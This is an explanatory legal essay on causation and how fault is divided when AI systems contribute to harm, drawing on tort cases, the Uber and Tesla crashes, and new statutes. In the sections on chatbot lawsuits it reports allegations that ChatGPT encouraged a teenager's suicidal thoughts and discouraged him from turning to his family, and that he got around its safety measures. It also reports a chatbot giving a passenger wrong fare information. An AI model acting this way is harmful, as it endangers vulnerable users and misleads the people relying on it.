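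Proof is even harder when one of two people must have caused the harm and nobody can tell which. In *Summers v. Tice* (Carter, 1948), two hunters both fired at a quail in the direction of a companion, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Both hunters were careless, but the pellet came from only one gun. Under the ordinary rules, Summers would have lost against both. The Supreme Court of California instead required each hunter to prove that the other had fired the shot. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole injury. Carter reasoned that the hunters had put Summers in this position, and that defendants usually know more than the injured person about what happened.

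The rule changes who has to prove causation without changing what counts as causation, so a hunter who could prove that the pellet came from the other gun would not have been liable. The rule also applies only among wrongdoers. Suppose a hospital used assistants from two vendors, both of which had carelessly failed to test them, and lost the log showing which assistant had sent a fatal order. A court could require each vendor to prove that its assistant did not send the order. If the order had come from either an assistant or a nurse, the court could not shift the burden in this way unless it first found some person or company at fault for the assistant's behaviour.

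### Merging fires

The but-for test also fails in the overdetermined version of the dosing case, even though nobody disputes the facts. Courts first faced this problem in cases about fires.

In *Kingston v. Chicago and North Western Railway*, sparks from a locomotive started a fire that joined another of unknown origin 940 feet from the plaintiff's property. The combined fire destroyed the property, as either would have done alone. Justice Owen (1927) of the Wisconsin Supreme Court held the railway liable for the entire loss, because otherwise two wrongdoers could each blame the other and both escape liability.

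Owen was still willing to excuse a defendant whose fire had merged with one started by lightning, or with a forest fire so large that it swallowed the smaller one. The railway's liability therefore depended on the origin of a fire it had not started. It lost because nothing suggested that the other fire was natural, and it was up to the railway to prove that it was.

Under the Third Restatement's rule for multiple sufficient causes, if each of several acts alone would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time, each counts as a factual cause. The NESS test gives the same answer. Sebok (2024), in *Damages*, explains that the rule applies even if one of the causes is innocent, but that it does not settle how much the wrongdoer should pay. A later draft on remedies answers most of that question, based on whether the second event was wrongful and when it happened.

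| Timing of two events that would each cause the same loss | Both wrongful | One wrongful, one innocent |
|---|---|---|
| At the same moment | Both wrongdoers can be liable | The draft takes no position on damages |
| One after the other, wrongful event first | The first wrongdoer pays for the whole loss | The wrongdoer pays only for losses before the innocent event |

Sebok finds the bottom row hard to justify. Suppose a careless cyclist ends the career of a basketball player on a five-year contract worth $1 million a year. A year later, just before the trial, the player suffers medical malpractice that would have ended the career anyway. Under the draft, the cyclist owes $5 million, but would owe only $1 million if the player had been struck by a disease instead of malpractice.

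The gap in the top row matters for AI. Kohn (2022), in *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes*, warned that the American Law Institute was considering whether to bar all compensation when the other cause was innocent. In Kohn's example, a nursing-home resident dies after catching COVID-19. The resident was exposed at the same time to staff whom the home had negligently left without protective equipment and to another resident who could not understand the risk because of a brain injury. If an innocent cause defeated the claim, the home could escape liability by pointing to the other resident.

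An AI system could play the same part. Suppose the patient sues over the nurse's order in the overdetermined version. The assistant cannot be negligent, so if the court traces the harm back only to the assistant's order, it finds an innocent second cause, and the defence can argue for paying nothing. But if the court goes back to the tests the developer skipped, it finds a second wrongdoer, and the argument fails. If the developer had tested carefully and still missed the error, the assistant's order would have a human origin but no wrongdoer behind it. Owen does not clearly cover that case, because the opinion refers in some places to a fire's human origin and in others to the negligence of "a responsible person".

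Courts are more lenient when people fail to act. According to Moore, when two omissions would each have been enough for the harm, most courts hold neither person liable, even if both had a duty to act. If one failure was natural, the person responsible for the other always avoids liability. Two nurses who both ignored their stop buttons would probably avoid liability for the overdose, although Sartorio would hold both responsible.

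### Many small causes

Sometimes no single cause is either necessary or sufficient. During the pandemic, British businesses claimed on insurance policies that covered losses from cases of disease within a set distance, typically 25 miles. The government had imposed its restrictions because of cases all over the country, and would have done so without the few near any one business. The insurers argued that the local cases had therefore not caused the losses. The UK Supreme Court disagreed in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021). It held that every case up to the date of a restriction was an equally effective cause of it, so one local case was enough.

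As a fallback, the insurers also argued that the court should weigh all the cases inside the radius against all those outside it. The outside group would always have outweighed the inside group. The judges called this approach unworkable and unreasonable. No single case outside the radius had a greater effect than a single case inside it, so the imbalance came entirely from how the insurers had grouped them.

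Suppose the prescribing assistant has learned to recommend the wrong dose from ten thousand careless approvals by nurses in different hospitals. By the court's reasoning, each approval could be a cause of the overdose even though no single approval made a difference. That would not mean each nurse owed the patient money. The court was interpreting contracts in which insurers had accepted certain risks for a fee, and nurses are not paid to insure patients in other hospitals.

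In criminal law, the US Supreme Court refused to go so far in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Nobody disputed that Marcus Burrage had sold heroin to Joshua Banka, who took it with several other drugs and died. Under a federal statute, Burrage faced at least twenty years in prison if the death "results from" the heroin. Medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed, but could not say whether Banka would have lived without it. The Court decided that this was not enough and reversed Burrage's conviction for the sale resulting in death.

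Justice Scalia explained the decision with baseball. If a team wins 1–0 on a home run, the victory results from that home run, but nobody would say that a 5–2 victory resulted from an early home run that made no difference. The government had proposed counting any drug that contributed to a fatal mixture if Banka would have lived without the mixture. This was another argument from grouping, since the mixture passes the but-for test even if no single drug does. Scalia objected that juries would not know how large a contribution had to be, and asked whether making death 5 per cent more likely would be enough. The US Supreme Court did not decide what rule applies when a drug would have been enough to kill by itself.

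The two courts used different tests for "cause", but this kind of cut-point dependence is harmless because they were answering different questions. An insurer has accepted money to bear a loss. A prosecutor seeking a twenty-year prison sentence must prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, and judges read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

### Directness

Once a court has found the factual causes, it needs a way to discard most of them. Some older rules were blunt. Under the "first house rule", a railway whose sparks burned down a town paid only for the houses the sparks set alight, not for those that caught fire from other houses. Supporters said the rule protected a young industry from ruin.

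The directness test is more flexible. A cause can be direct even if many events separate it from the harm, as long as none of them breaks the connection. In a case from the First World War, a German submarine torpedoed a ship, which reached a harbour, lay exposed to wind and waves, and sank three days later. The House of Lords held that the torpedo was the proximate cause. Hamblen and Leggatt explain that, in insurance cases like this one, judges ask whether the event made the loss inevitable in the ordinary course of events. Human actions in between do not usually break the connection unless they are "wholly unreasonable or erratic".

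By this standard, the untested release is a direct cause of the overdose if busy nurses ordinarily accept the on-screen recommendation. A nurse who dismissed three alarms before approving the dose might have acted erratically enough to break the causal link between the release and the overdose.

### Foreseeability and the risk that made the conduct wrong

Other courts limit liability to harm that the defendant could have foreseen. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), railway guards helped a passenger onto a moving train and dislodged a package, which turned out to contain fireworks. The explosion knocked over scales further along the platform, and they injured Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court ruled against her. Judge Cardozo wrote for the majority that the guards owed no duty of care to someone they could not have foreseen endangering. Judge Andrews dissented and treated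 the case as a question of proximate cause, which he considered a matter of "practical politics" rather than logic.

The leading case in English law began in Sydney Harbour, where the crew of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil. Sparks from welding on a nearby wharf set the oil alight, and the wharf burned. The trial judge found that the defendants could not reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. In 1961 the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Australia, refused to follow an earlier English decision that made careless people liable for all direct consequences of their acts, foreseeable or not. It held that the defendants were not liable for the fire.

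The developer in the dosing case would probably lose under this test as well, because wrong doses are an obvious result of not testing how a prescribing product converts units. Moore objects that the test is often redundant. If a court has found the developer careless because it should have foreseen injuries like this one, the court has already decided that the injury was foreseeable. The test matters only when the harm that happened differs from the harm that made the conduct careless.

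A third limit, the "harm within the risk" test, deals with that mismatch by making people liable only for the kind of harm that made their conduct wrongful. Dropping a can of nitroglycerine is careless because the can might explode. If it instead cuts somebody's toe and the person bleeds to death, the death falls outside that risk. Skipping the unit tests was wrong because patients might get the wrong dose, and the patient did. But if the faulty conversion had merely set off a loud alarm and startled a visitor into falling downstairs, the developer could argue that the fall had nothing to do with why the tests mattered.

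Some courts get similar results by looking only at the aspect of the conduct that made it wrongful. Moore discusses a train that was hit by a falling tree because speeding had brought it to that spot at that moment. The train would have missed the tree at either a lower or a higher speed, so the speeding as such was not the cause. Similarly, if the hospital had forgotten to renew its licence for the assistant, continuing to use the assistant would have been wrong, but the missing renewal would not have made the calculator misread decilitres.

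The thin-skull rule fits poorly with both the foreseeability test and the harm-within-the-risk test. Someone who carelessly causes a minor injury is liable for the victim's death if an unknown condition makes the injury fatal, however rare the condition. A developer whose product gave a slightly excessive dose would therefore be liable if an undetected disorder made that dose fatal, although hardly anyone would have foreseen a death.

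### Unpredictable outputs

Developers often cannot predict exactly what a language model will write, but they can still be liable, because courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not every detail. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the explosion badly burned him. The House of Lords accepted that nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but held the workers' employer liable because a child burning himself on a lamp was foreseeable. Likewise, if the developer should have foreseen wrong doses, it need not have foreseen the particular patient, medicine or text.

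The difficulty is deciding how broadly to describe the kind of harm. The overdose is easy to foresee if it is described as "a dosing error", but much harder if it is described as "a tenfold error caused by a model passing a decilitre figure to a calculator that expected litres". If the description is as broad as "something harmful", a developer who knows that its model is unpredictable could foresee every harm, and foreseeability would set no limit. A sensible description has to be specific enough for a careful developer to know what to guard against. "A dosing error" is specific enough, since a test of unit conversions would have guarded against it.

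Some outputs would still fall outside the limit. If the assistant falsely told a patient's sister that the patient had died, and the shock gave her a heart attack, a developer with no warning of such behaviour would have a strong defence. The defence would weaken after the first reported incident, because developers could then foresee another.

### Free, deliberate and informed acts

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré offered the best-known account of what breaks a causal connection. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), they argued that people ordinarily treat two sorts of events as causes and the rest as background conditions. The two are free, deliberate and informed human acts, and coincidences, meaning very unlikely conjunctions of events. Tracing stops at either one. If someone drops a lit cigarette in a forest and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on the dying embers,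 the stranger caused the fire and the smoker did not. *Causation Outside the Law* explains that Hart and Honoré thought this distinction between causes and "mere conditions" was often a matter of fact and not of legal policy.

Courts have adopted much of this. According to Moore, they usually require several things before a later person's act relieves an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility. The later person must act voluntarily, without coercion, and for reasons the earlier wrongdoer did not supply. That person must also intend the harm or, in some cases, act recklessly, so carelessness is not enough. Finally, the person must be a responsible agent, which excludes young children and people who are insane or very drunk.

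The nurse's approval fails several of these conditions. The nurse did not know that the dose was wrong, was careless at most, and acted because the assistant recommended it. The harm can therefore be traced past the nurse to the hospital and the developer. On Hart and Honoré's account, a ward manager could stop tracing at the approval only if the nurse had recognised the overdose and approved it in order to hurt the patient.

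Under this test, the assistant's own output would not end the tracing before it reaches the developer. The assistant did not know that it had confused the units, so its recommendation was not an informed act, and Porter and colleagues would deny that it was a free one. The test depends on whether the actor is responsible for what it does, not on whether it is a legal person. A four-year-old is a legal person, yet the child's act does not normally relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability.

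The result can be harsh on the people behind an AI system. If the AI that hacked bank accounts in Carro and Lagnado's story had been a human assistant, the user could argue that a free and deliberate crime had intervened. As long as courts deny that AI systems are responsible agents, the user of an AI cannot rely on this argument and would have to argue instead that the hacking was unforeseeable. If an AI system one day met the conditions for responsible agency but still had no money and could not be sued, Hart and Honoré's reasoning would trace the harm back no further than the AI, and judges would have good reason to reject that reasoning.

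The developer could also call the output a coincidence, which needs no responsible agent, but that describes the dosing case poorly because the error came from the conversion that the developer had failed to test. The argument might work if a power surge had corrupted the calculator's memory. It fails for the hospital because some courts ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the intervening event, and a hospital that knows one recommendation in fifty is wrong can foresee another wrong one.

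A hacker who altered the recommendation would be a stronger candidate for an intervening cause, because the hacker acts freely, deliberately and with full knowledge. The developer might still be liable if its fault was poor security. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a client's house unlocked and a thief stole from it. The English Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because theft was what locking the door should have prevented.

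### The realists and Moore

American legal realists, who looked for the policies behind judges' reasoning, thought that talk of broken causal chains disguised choices about who ought to pay. Henry Edgerton made this point in 1924 using the two-fire cases. Courts then tended to say that a careless defendant's fire had caused the damage if someone was also to blame for the other fire, but not if the other fire was natural or innocent. The defendant's fire was just as fierce in both situations, so Edgerton concluded that the courts were relying on their sense of justice and the interests of society, even when they claimed to be finding facts.

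The argument is strong against the old cases but weaker against the Third Restatement, which counts the defendant's fire as a cause in both situations. Under the Restatement, the other fire's origin can affect only damages, a separate question where one can admit that policy plays a part.

*Causation in the law* (Wright 2001) reports that some sceptics would abandon causation and apply social goals directly, some would redefine it in terms of those goals, and others would keep the word as useful rhetoric. Many legal economists would place liability on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply, without deciding who "really" caused it. In the dosing case this is probably the developer, who can test a conversion once, whereas nurses would have to check every dose for as long as the product is in use.

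Moore replies that such tests are unacceptable to anyone who thinks the purpose of these laws is justice. If the developer owes the patient compensation because it wrongfully harmed the patient, a court must determine whether the developer did so, and it cannot do that by weighing policies. The disagreement is therefore partly about the purpose of liability, since someone who cares only about preventing overdoses has little reason to share Moore's worry.

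Moore also considers Hart and Honoré's account incomplete. It explains why a causal connection might break suddenly, but Moore thinks that a connection can also fade. Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon may be necessary for someone to be reading an encyclopedia today, but it contributes almost nothing to that event. The harm-within-the-risk test has the same gap, because it matches a harm to a risk without considering how the harm came about. Under this test, a bomber is still responsible for the explosion when a stranger relights the fuse, although courts would not hold the bomber responsible.

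Critics answer that distance and delay are irrelevant. Poisoned sweets are just as deadly after crossing a continent, and a buried bomb can kill years later. Moore suggests that distance may be only a rough guide to how many events lie between a cause and its effect. Counting events would matter for AI products, where a training decision can pass through many updates, companies and users before anyone gets hurt. But it would also bring back the problem of how to count, since an engineer can describe the same software process as three events or three hundred.

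Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, draws a more radical conclusion from the idea that contributions vary, arguing that defendants should pay only in proportion to how much their wrongdoing contributed to the harm. Kaiserman admits that this would change existing law. His proposal could leave the patient in the dosing case without full compensation if a malfunction that was nobody's fault contributed to the harm. And if Baron and colleagues are right that some contributions cannot be ranked, courts would often be unable to calculate the payments.

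### How accident investigators stop

Accident investigators also have to choose how far back to trace a harm, but they don't have to decide who pays. International rules make preventing future accidents the only aim of air accident investigations. Rasmussen observed that investigators tend to stop tracing when they run out of information, reach a familiar kind of event that seems to explain what happened, or find something they know how to fix. When people want to allocate responsibility, they look instead for someone who made a mistake and had control over their actions.

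The causes extend further back than any of these stopping points. "Human error" is a familiar explanation, so an investigator who reaches the nurse may feel that the overdose needs no other. An investigator may also stop at "the model got it wrong" if engineers cannot explain why the model wrote a particular figure. But the investigator may still be able to examine the developer's decision to skip tests, which probably left emails and schedules behind.

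Leveson's criticism is broader because it applies to event chains wherever they begin. An analyst has to pick the first event in a chain, and Leveson regards that choice as largely arbitrary. Chains also make failures look more independent than they are. Before the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, several safety systems were out of action, including a refrigeration unit and a flare tower for burning off escaping gas. The plant had been cutting costs, which makes these failures much less surprising. An analyst who lists them separately, without mentioning the cost-cutting, makes the disaster look like terrible luck. In the dosing case, financial pressure might have led the hospital both to switch off a check that slowed the ward down and to give each nurse too many patients.

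Leveson would therefore examine how an organisation controls its hazards instead of searching for a first event. An investigator would ask who was supposed to ensure safe doses, what information they had, and why their controls failed. This gives a better picture of what to change, but the investigator still has to stop somewhere, because the hospital's budget depends on a government, which depends on voters. Investigators usually stop at the last organisation that might act on their recommendations.

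### Principled and practical stopping points

A stopping point is principled if it is justified by how the conduct relates to the harm. The harm-within-the-risk test meets this standard because it connects the injury to what was wrong with the conduct. Hart and Honoré's stopping point, a person's knowing choice to cause harm, also meets it because that choice makes the person responsible for the outcome. Foreseeability has a principled basis in fairness, since people cannot guard against what they cannot anticipate, but advocates can influence the result by how they describe the harm.

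Other stopping points are practical. The first-house rule, for example, protected railways. An investigator may reasonably stop because the logs are missing or a fix is available, but that doesn't show that earlier events were blameless. The rule in *Summers v. Tice* rests on fairness, but it is also practical because it lets a court decide a case when it cannot discover the cause. Moore's idea of fading causation would supply a principle if causation comes in degrees, but any exact cut-off would still be a matter of convenience.

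Principled limits can also conflict. Suppose the nurse notices the assistant's mistake, realises it would provide cover, and approves the overdose out of malice. Hart and Honoré would stop tracing the harm at the nurse. The harm-within-the-risk test allows tracing it back to the developer, because the patient suffered the kind of injury that made it wrong to release the product untested. Many courts would side with Hart and Honoré unless the developer had a duty to guard against malicious users. Either way, a hospital deciding whether to keep the assistant should trace the harm back to the conversion, because another nurse might approve the same dose by mistake.

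## How courts and statutes divide fault when AI was involved

After a court decides who is liable for a harm, it must decide how much each party pays. In most American states, jurors assign each party a percentage of the fault, and the judge converts the percentages into money. The rules for this conversion vary so much that the same verdict can leave a victim with nothing in one state and almost full compensation in another.

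### One loss under five rules

Suppose an AI system helps cause a harm that costs someone $100,000, and the person who used the AI has no money. Jurors find the victim 10 per cent at fault, the user 60 per cent, and the deployer, the company that offered the AI to the public, 30 per cent. The AI gets no percentage because it is not a legal person.

Under comparative fault, the usual American rule, the court reduces the award by the victim's share of the fault, which leaves $90,000. A few states keep an older rule, contributory negligence, under which a victim who is even slightly at fault gets nothing.

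The next step is to divide the $90,000 between the defendants. Suppose the user, whose share is $60,000, cannot pay. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim collects just $30,000, all from the deployer. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $90,000 from either defendant. The deployer then pays all of it and gets a right to recover $60,000 that the user cannot pay. The choice of rule therefore decides whether the victim or the deployer loses the user's $60,000.

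Some states compromise by spreading the missing share among everyone else at fault, including the victim. Nguyen and colleagues found that modern American law usually does this in proportion to fault. In one case they cite, the remaining shares of 10 and 40 per cent became 20 and 80. In the example here, the victim's 10 and the deployer's 30 become 25 and 75. Nguyen and colleagues found equal splitting only where the law divides liability by head count.

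| Rule | Deployer pays | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $100,000 |
| Comparative fault, several liability | $30,000 | $70,000 |
| Comparative fault, user's share split equally | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Comparative fault, user's share split in proportion | $75,000 | $25,000 |
| Comparative fault, joint and several liability | $90,000 | $10,000 |

Equal splitting has the same weakness as the Shapley value. If the deployer's 30 per cent is divided between two companies with 15 per cent each, three parties absorb the user's share instead of two, and the victim's loss falls from $40,000 to $30,000. Under a proportional split, the victim loses $25,000 however many companies share the deployer's 30 per cent.

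### When one percentage point costs $40,000

Many states switch from one rule to another at a threshold, most often 50 or 51 per cent. Suppose a defendant is jointly and severally liable only if its share of the fault is at least 51 per cent. If the jury assigns 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the user and 50 to the deployer, the deployer pays $50,000. If the jury moves one point from the user to the deployer, the deployer pays $90,000.

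Victims face a similar cutoff. In a state that bars claims by anyone who is at least half to blame, a victim at 49 per cent can recover up to $51,000, and a victim at 50 per cent recovers nothing. Jurors may adjust their findings to avoid this. Best and Donohue, whose work Nguyen and colleagues describe, found that juries assigned victims more than 50 per cent of the blame less often in states where that would bar the claim. The states may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the rule caused the difference.

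Grouping parties together can also push their combined share of fault over a liability threshold. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, jurors put 19 per cent of the fault on an employee and 45 per cent on the employer. The court added the two shares because an employer is liable for its employee's share. The total, 64 per cent, exceeded Pennsylvania's 60 per cent threshold and made the employer jointly and severally liable.

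If an AI system took the employee's place, a court that treated it like an employee would again assign the company 64 per cent of the fault. If jurors instead removed the AI and scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, the company would have 45/81 of the fault, about 56 per cent, and would stay under the threshold, even though its conduct was the same in both cases.

### What the percentages measure

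Lawyers disagree about what jurors are estimating when they divide fault. Under the Third Restatement's volume on apportionment, jurors should consider how unreasonable each party's conduct was, what each party knew or intended, and how strongly the conduct was connected to the harm. According to the Restatement, jurors can't divide fault by degree of factual causation, because an act either was a factual cause of a harm or was not.

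The Restatement explains the last of these, the strength of the connection, by such things as how roundabout it was and how well the harm matched the risk. Those considerations belong to proximate cause, so the Restatement can use them without contradicting itself, even though "strength" sounds like degrees of causation. But it gives no way to weigh them against carelessness. Two sensible juries could assign the deployer 48 and 53 per cent of the fault on the same evidence, and a threshold of 51 per cent would turn that difference into tens of thousands of dollars.

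Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, takes the opposite view, that the percentages should track causal contribution, because these laws are meant to make wrongdoers repair the harm they did.

One of Kaiserman's examples involves a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm. In the corrected figures from Kaiserman's *Partial Liability—Corrigendum* (2017), the chance of the outcome is 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rain. Each cause's contribution is its figure divided by the sum of both, so the drunkenness contributed 0.9/1.1, or about 82 per cent, and the rain about 18 per cent.

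If the loss is $100,000, Kaiserman's driver pays about $82,000 and the victim bears the rest. Under comparative fault, the driver pays everything because rain can't be at fault. An AI malfunction that was nobody's fault would likewise not reduce what the driver pays.

The two approaches also differ when a malicious person contributes little and a careless one contributes a lot. Jurors who follow the Restatement can give the malicious person the larger share, but Kaiserman's principle gives it to the careless one.

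The result here also depends on how causes are grouped. Suppose an investigator lists the wet road and the poor visibility separately, and the chance of a crash is 0.15 given either alone. If the formula extends to three causes in the obvious way, the drunkenness contributed 0.9/1.2, and the amount the driver owes falls to $75,000 even though the storm is the same. Dividing by fault avoids this particular problem because neither the road nor the visibility can be at fault.

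### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road. Accident investigators and prosecutors both examined the crash but cut its history at different points.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named one "probable cause", the safety driver's failure to watch the road because of a phone. It listed as contributing factors that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its safety drivers badly, and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of automated-vehicle testing.

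The board's findings make this ranking look odd. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) reports that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not recognise her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had switched off the car's automatic braking. The board thought that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to react. The driver's inattention is therefore a likely but-for cause, but Uber's failure to supervise the driver may well be one too, since better supervision might have kept the driver watching the road. The but-for test doesn't justify singling out either one as the "probable cause".

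Visual Expert, a consultancy's website, calls the board's conclusions "highly surprising" for this reason. Even the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, seemed to emphasise organisational failures instead. In Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019), he describes the collision as "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that did not put safety first.

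The ranking has limited legal force. The board investigates to prevent accidents, and federal law bars people from using its reports as evidence in suits for damages. Uber also settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no jury divided the fault between the company and the driver.

Arizona prosecutors announced in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, eight months before the board published its findings about the company's safety culture. In 2020 they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and the judge imposed three years of probation.

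The investigators and the prosecutors could reach different conclusions without either being wrong, because only the prosecutors had to prove a crime. The prosecutors' choice to charge Vasquez but not Uber is harder to defend, since both decisions concerned criminal liability and Uber's poor supervision was part of the reason Vasquez could keep looking at a phone during the 19-minute drive. The best defence is that prosecutors had video showing where Vasquez was looking, whereas a case against Uber would have needed evidence that the company's conduct met the definition of a crime. That explains why they did not charge Uber, but it does not show that Uber was less to blame.

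### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A jury divided the fault for a crash in Key Largo, Florida. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour while looking for a phone he had dropped. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was switched on. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that in August 2025 jurors found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Autopilot had no share of its own, so anything the software did wrong could count only as part of Tesla's share.

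The jury set compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses, at $129 million. Florida generally applies several liability, so Tesla owed 33 per cent of that, about $42.6 million. Under joint and several liability, the victims could have collected the whole $129 million from Tesla.

The jurors added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, concluding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

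Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and summarises a brief that the Chamber and its allies filed on 9 July. They argue that the verdict would expand product-liability law by requiring carmakers to adopt features that are not standard, and that the punitive award is excessive.

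On the same day, the Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free enterprise, filed a brief challenging only the punitive award. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the foundation's lawyer Jay DeSanto points out that the jury found the driver "primarily responsible". The foundation also argues that nothing Tesla did was reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

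Only the argument about reprehensible conduct addresses the central question in punitive damages. McGee's 67 per cent shows that the jurors thought McGee was more at fault than Tesla, but not how bad Tesla's conduct was. Inferring that Tesla did little wrong because its share was small would repeat the pie fallacy. If McGee had also been driving drunk, Tesla's percentage would probably have been lower, even though Tesla would have designed and sold the same car.

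### When the user is also the victim

McGee was the user in that case, and other people were the victims. In lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, the user and the victim are the same person, which changes the arguments about causation.

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of conversations with Character Technologies' chatbots. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act that relieves earlier wrongdoers of liability, with exceptions, such as when the defendant had a duty to prevent it. Garcia's lawyers argued that the company had designed a product that was dangerous for children and could have foreseen the harm.

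In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed. One was that Google was liable as the maker of a component, which implies that the chatbot had more than one contributor. Conway ruled only that Garcia's allegations, if true, could support a case. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what caused the death at issue.

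Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. They later alleged that OpenAI had weakened its rules for how ChatGPT should respond to users who talk about self-harm, rules they say existed to prevent deaths like Adam's.

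OpenAI denied causing the death in its answer of November 2025. It said Adam had been at serious risk for years before using ChatGPT, which is an argument that ChatGPT was not a but-for cause. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that Adam had broken the terms of use by getting around ChatGPT's safety measures.

OpenAI's argument from its terms of use resembles the vendor's reliance on its manual in the dosing case, because each company wrote the rules it relies on. The argument is weak if OpenAI could foresee that distressed teenagers would get around the safety measures, since the measures were meant to protect them. It would be stronger against an adult who had gone to unusual lengths to get around them. Even if the argument does not defeat the claim, a jury could treat Adam's conduct as comparative fault and reduce the award.

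### California's ban on blaming the AI

OpenAI blamed the way Adam used ChatGPT, not ChatGPT itself. A California law known as AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, now bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had avoided liability by blaming an AI system before lawmakers acted, but it described an attempt by Air Canada. The airline's chatbot had given a passenger, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt 812 dollars.

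AB 316 excludes the AI from those who may bear blame and stops a defendant from ending the search for causes at the AI. It leaves almost everything else to the court. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, had worried that judges would read the bill as banning any evidence about an AI system. The final text, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity".

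This makes the ban narrower than it sounds. In the dosing case, the developer could not tell a California jury that the assistant acted on its own. It could still argue, perhaps with much of the same evidence, that nobody could have foreseen the error. The law firm Baker Botts also calls the ban narrow. Its main effect may be to stop jurors from assigning part of the blame to a party that cannot pay.

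The developer could still blame the nurse, but how much that helps depends on the kind of loss. In California, defendants are jointly and severally liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each owes only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. If the jury put half the fault on the nurse, the developer would owe less for the patient's pain but might still have to pay every medical bill.

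### Colorado's split between developers and deployers

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor approved in May 2026, specifies who shares the fault and replaces the state's earlier AI Act. It covers decisions from 1 January 2027 in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026), the start date depends on the attorney general finishing the necessary rules in time. The attorney general's office published draft rules for comment in August.

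The section on fault applies only to lawsuits over unlawful discrimination, so it would not cover the dosing case. Suppose an employer ranks job applicants with a program that marks down older people. The court must divide fault between the developer and the employer, as deployer, according to their "relative fault".

The developer drops out of the case if the employer used the program in a way that the developer did not intend, document, market, advertise, configure or agree to by contract. Lawmakers fixed this stopping point in advance. Any one item on the list is enough to keep the developer in the case, so a developer can't protect itself just by writing a narrow manual. If its advertisements promise to find the best managers, it stays in the case even if the manual says the program is only for warehouse jobs.

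Other provisions limit how far companies can change the division of fault. A contract that makes one company cover another's liability for the other's own discriminatory acts or omissions is generally void, although both may buy insurance. The maker of a component counts as a developer if it designed or marketed the component for this kind of decision, but not if someone built the component into the program without the maker's knowledge. Grouping therefore depends partly on what the maker intended and knew, not just on how an engineer would divide the software.

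The statute does not define relative fault, so courts must decide what it means. It creates no new joint and several liability but preserves whatever existing law allows. If the developer goes bankrupt, a court will have to decide under that existing law whether the employer pays the developer's share.

### The European Union's product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) does not divide fault when an injured person makes a claim. It treats software as a product, and the injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. When technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court must presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, unless the defendant disproves it. Member states must apply the directive to products that companies put on the market after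 8 December 2026.

If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can collect the full amount from any of them. A manufacturer is also liable for defective components that it built into its product or allowed others to add. So it makes no difference to the patient in the dosing case whether the model and the calculator came from one company or two.

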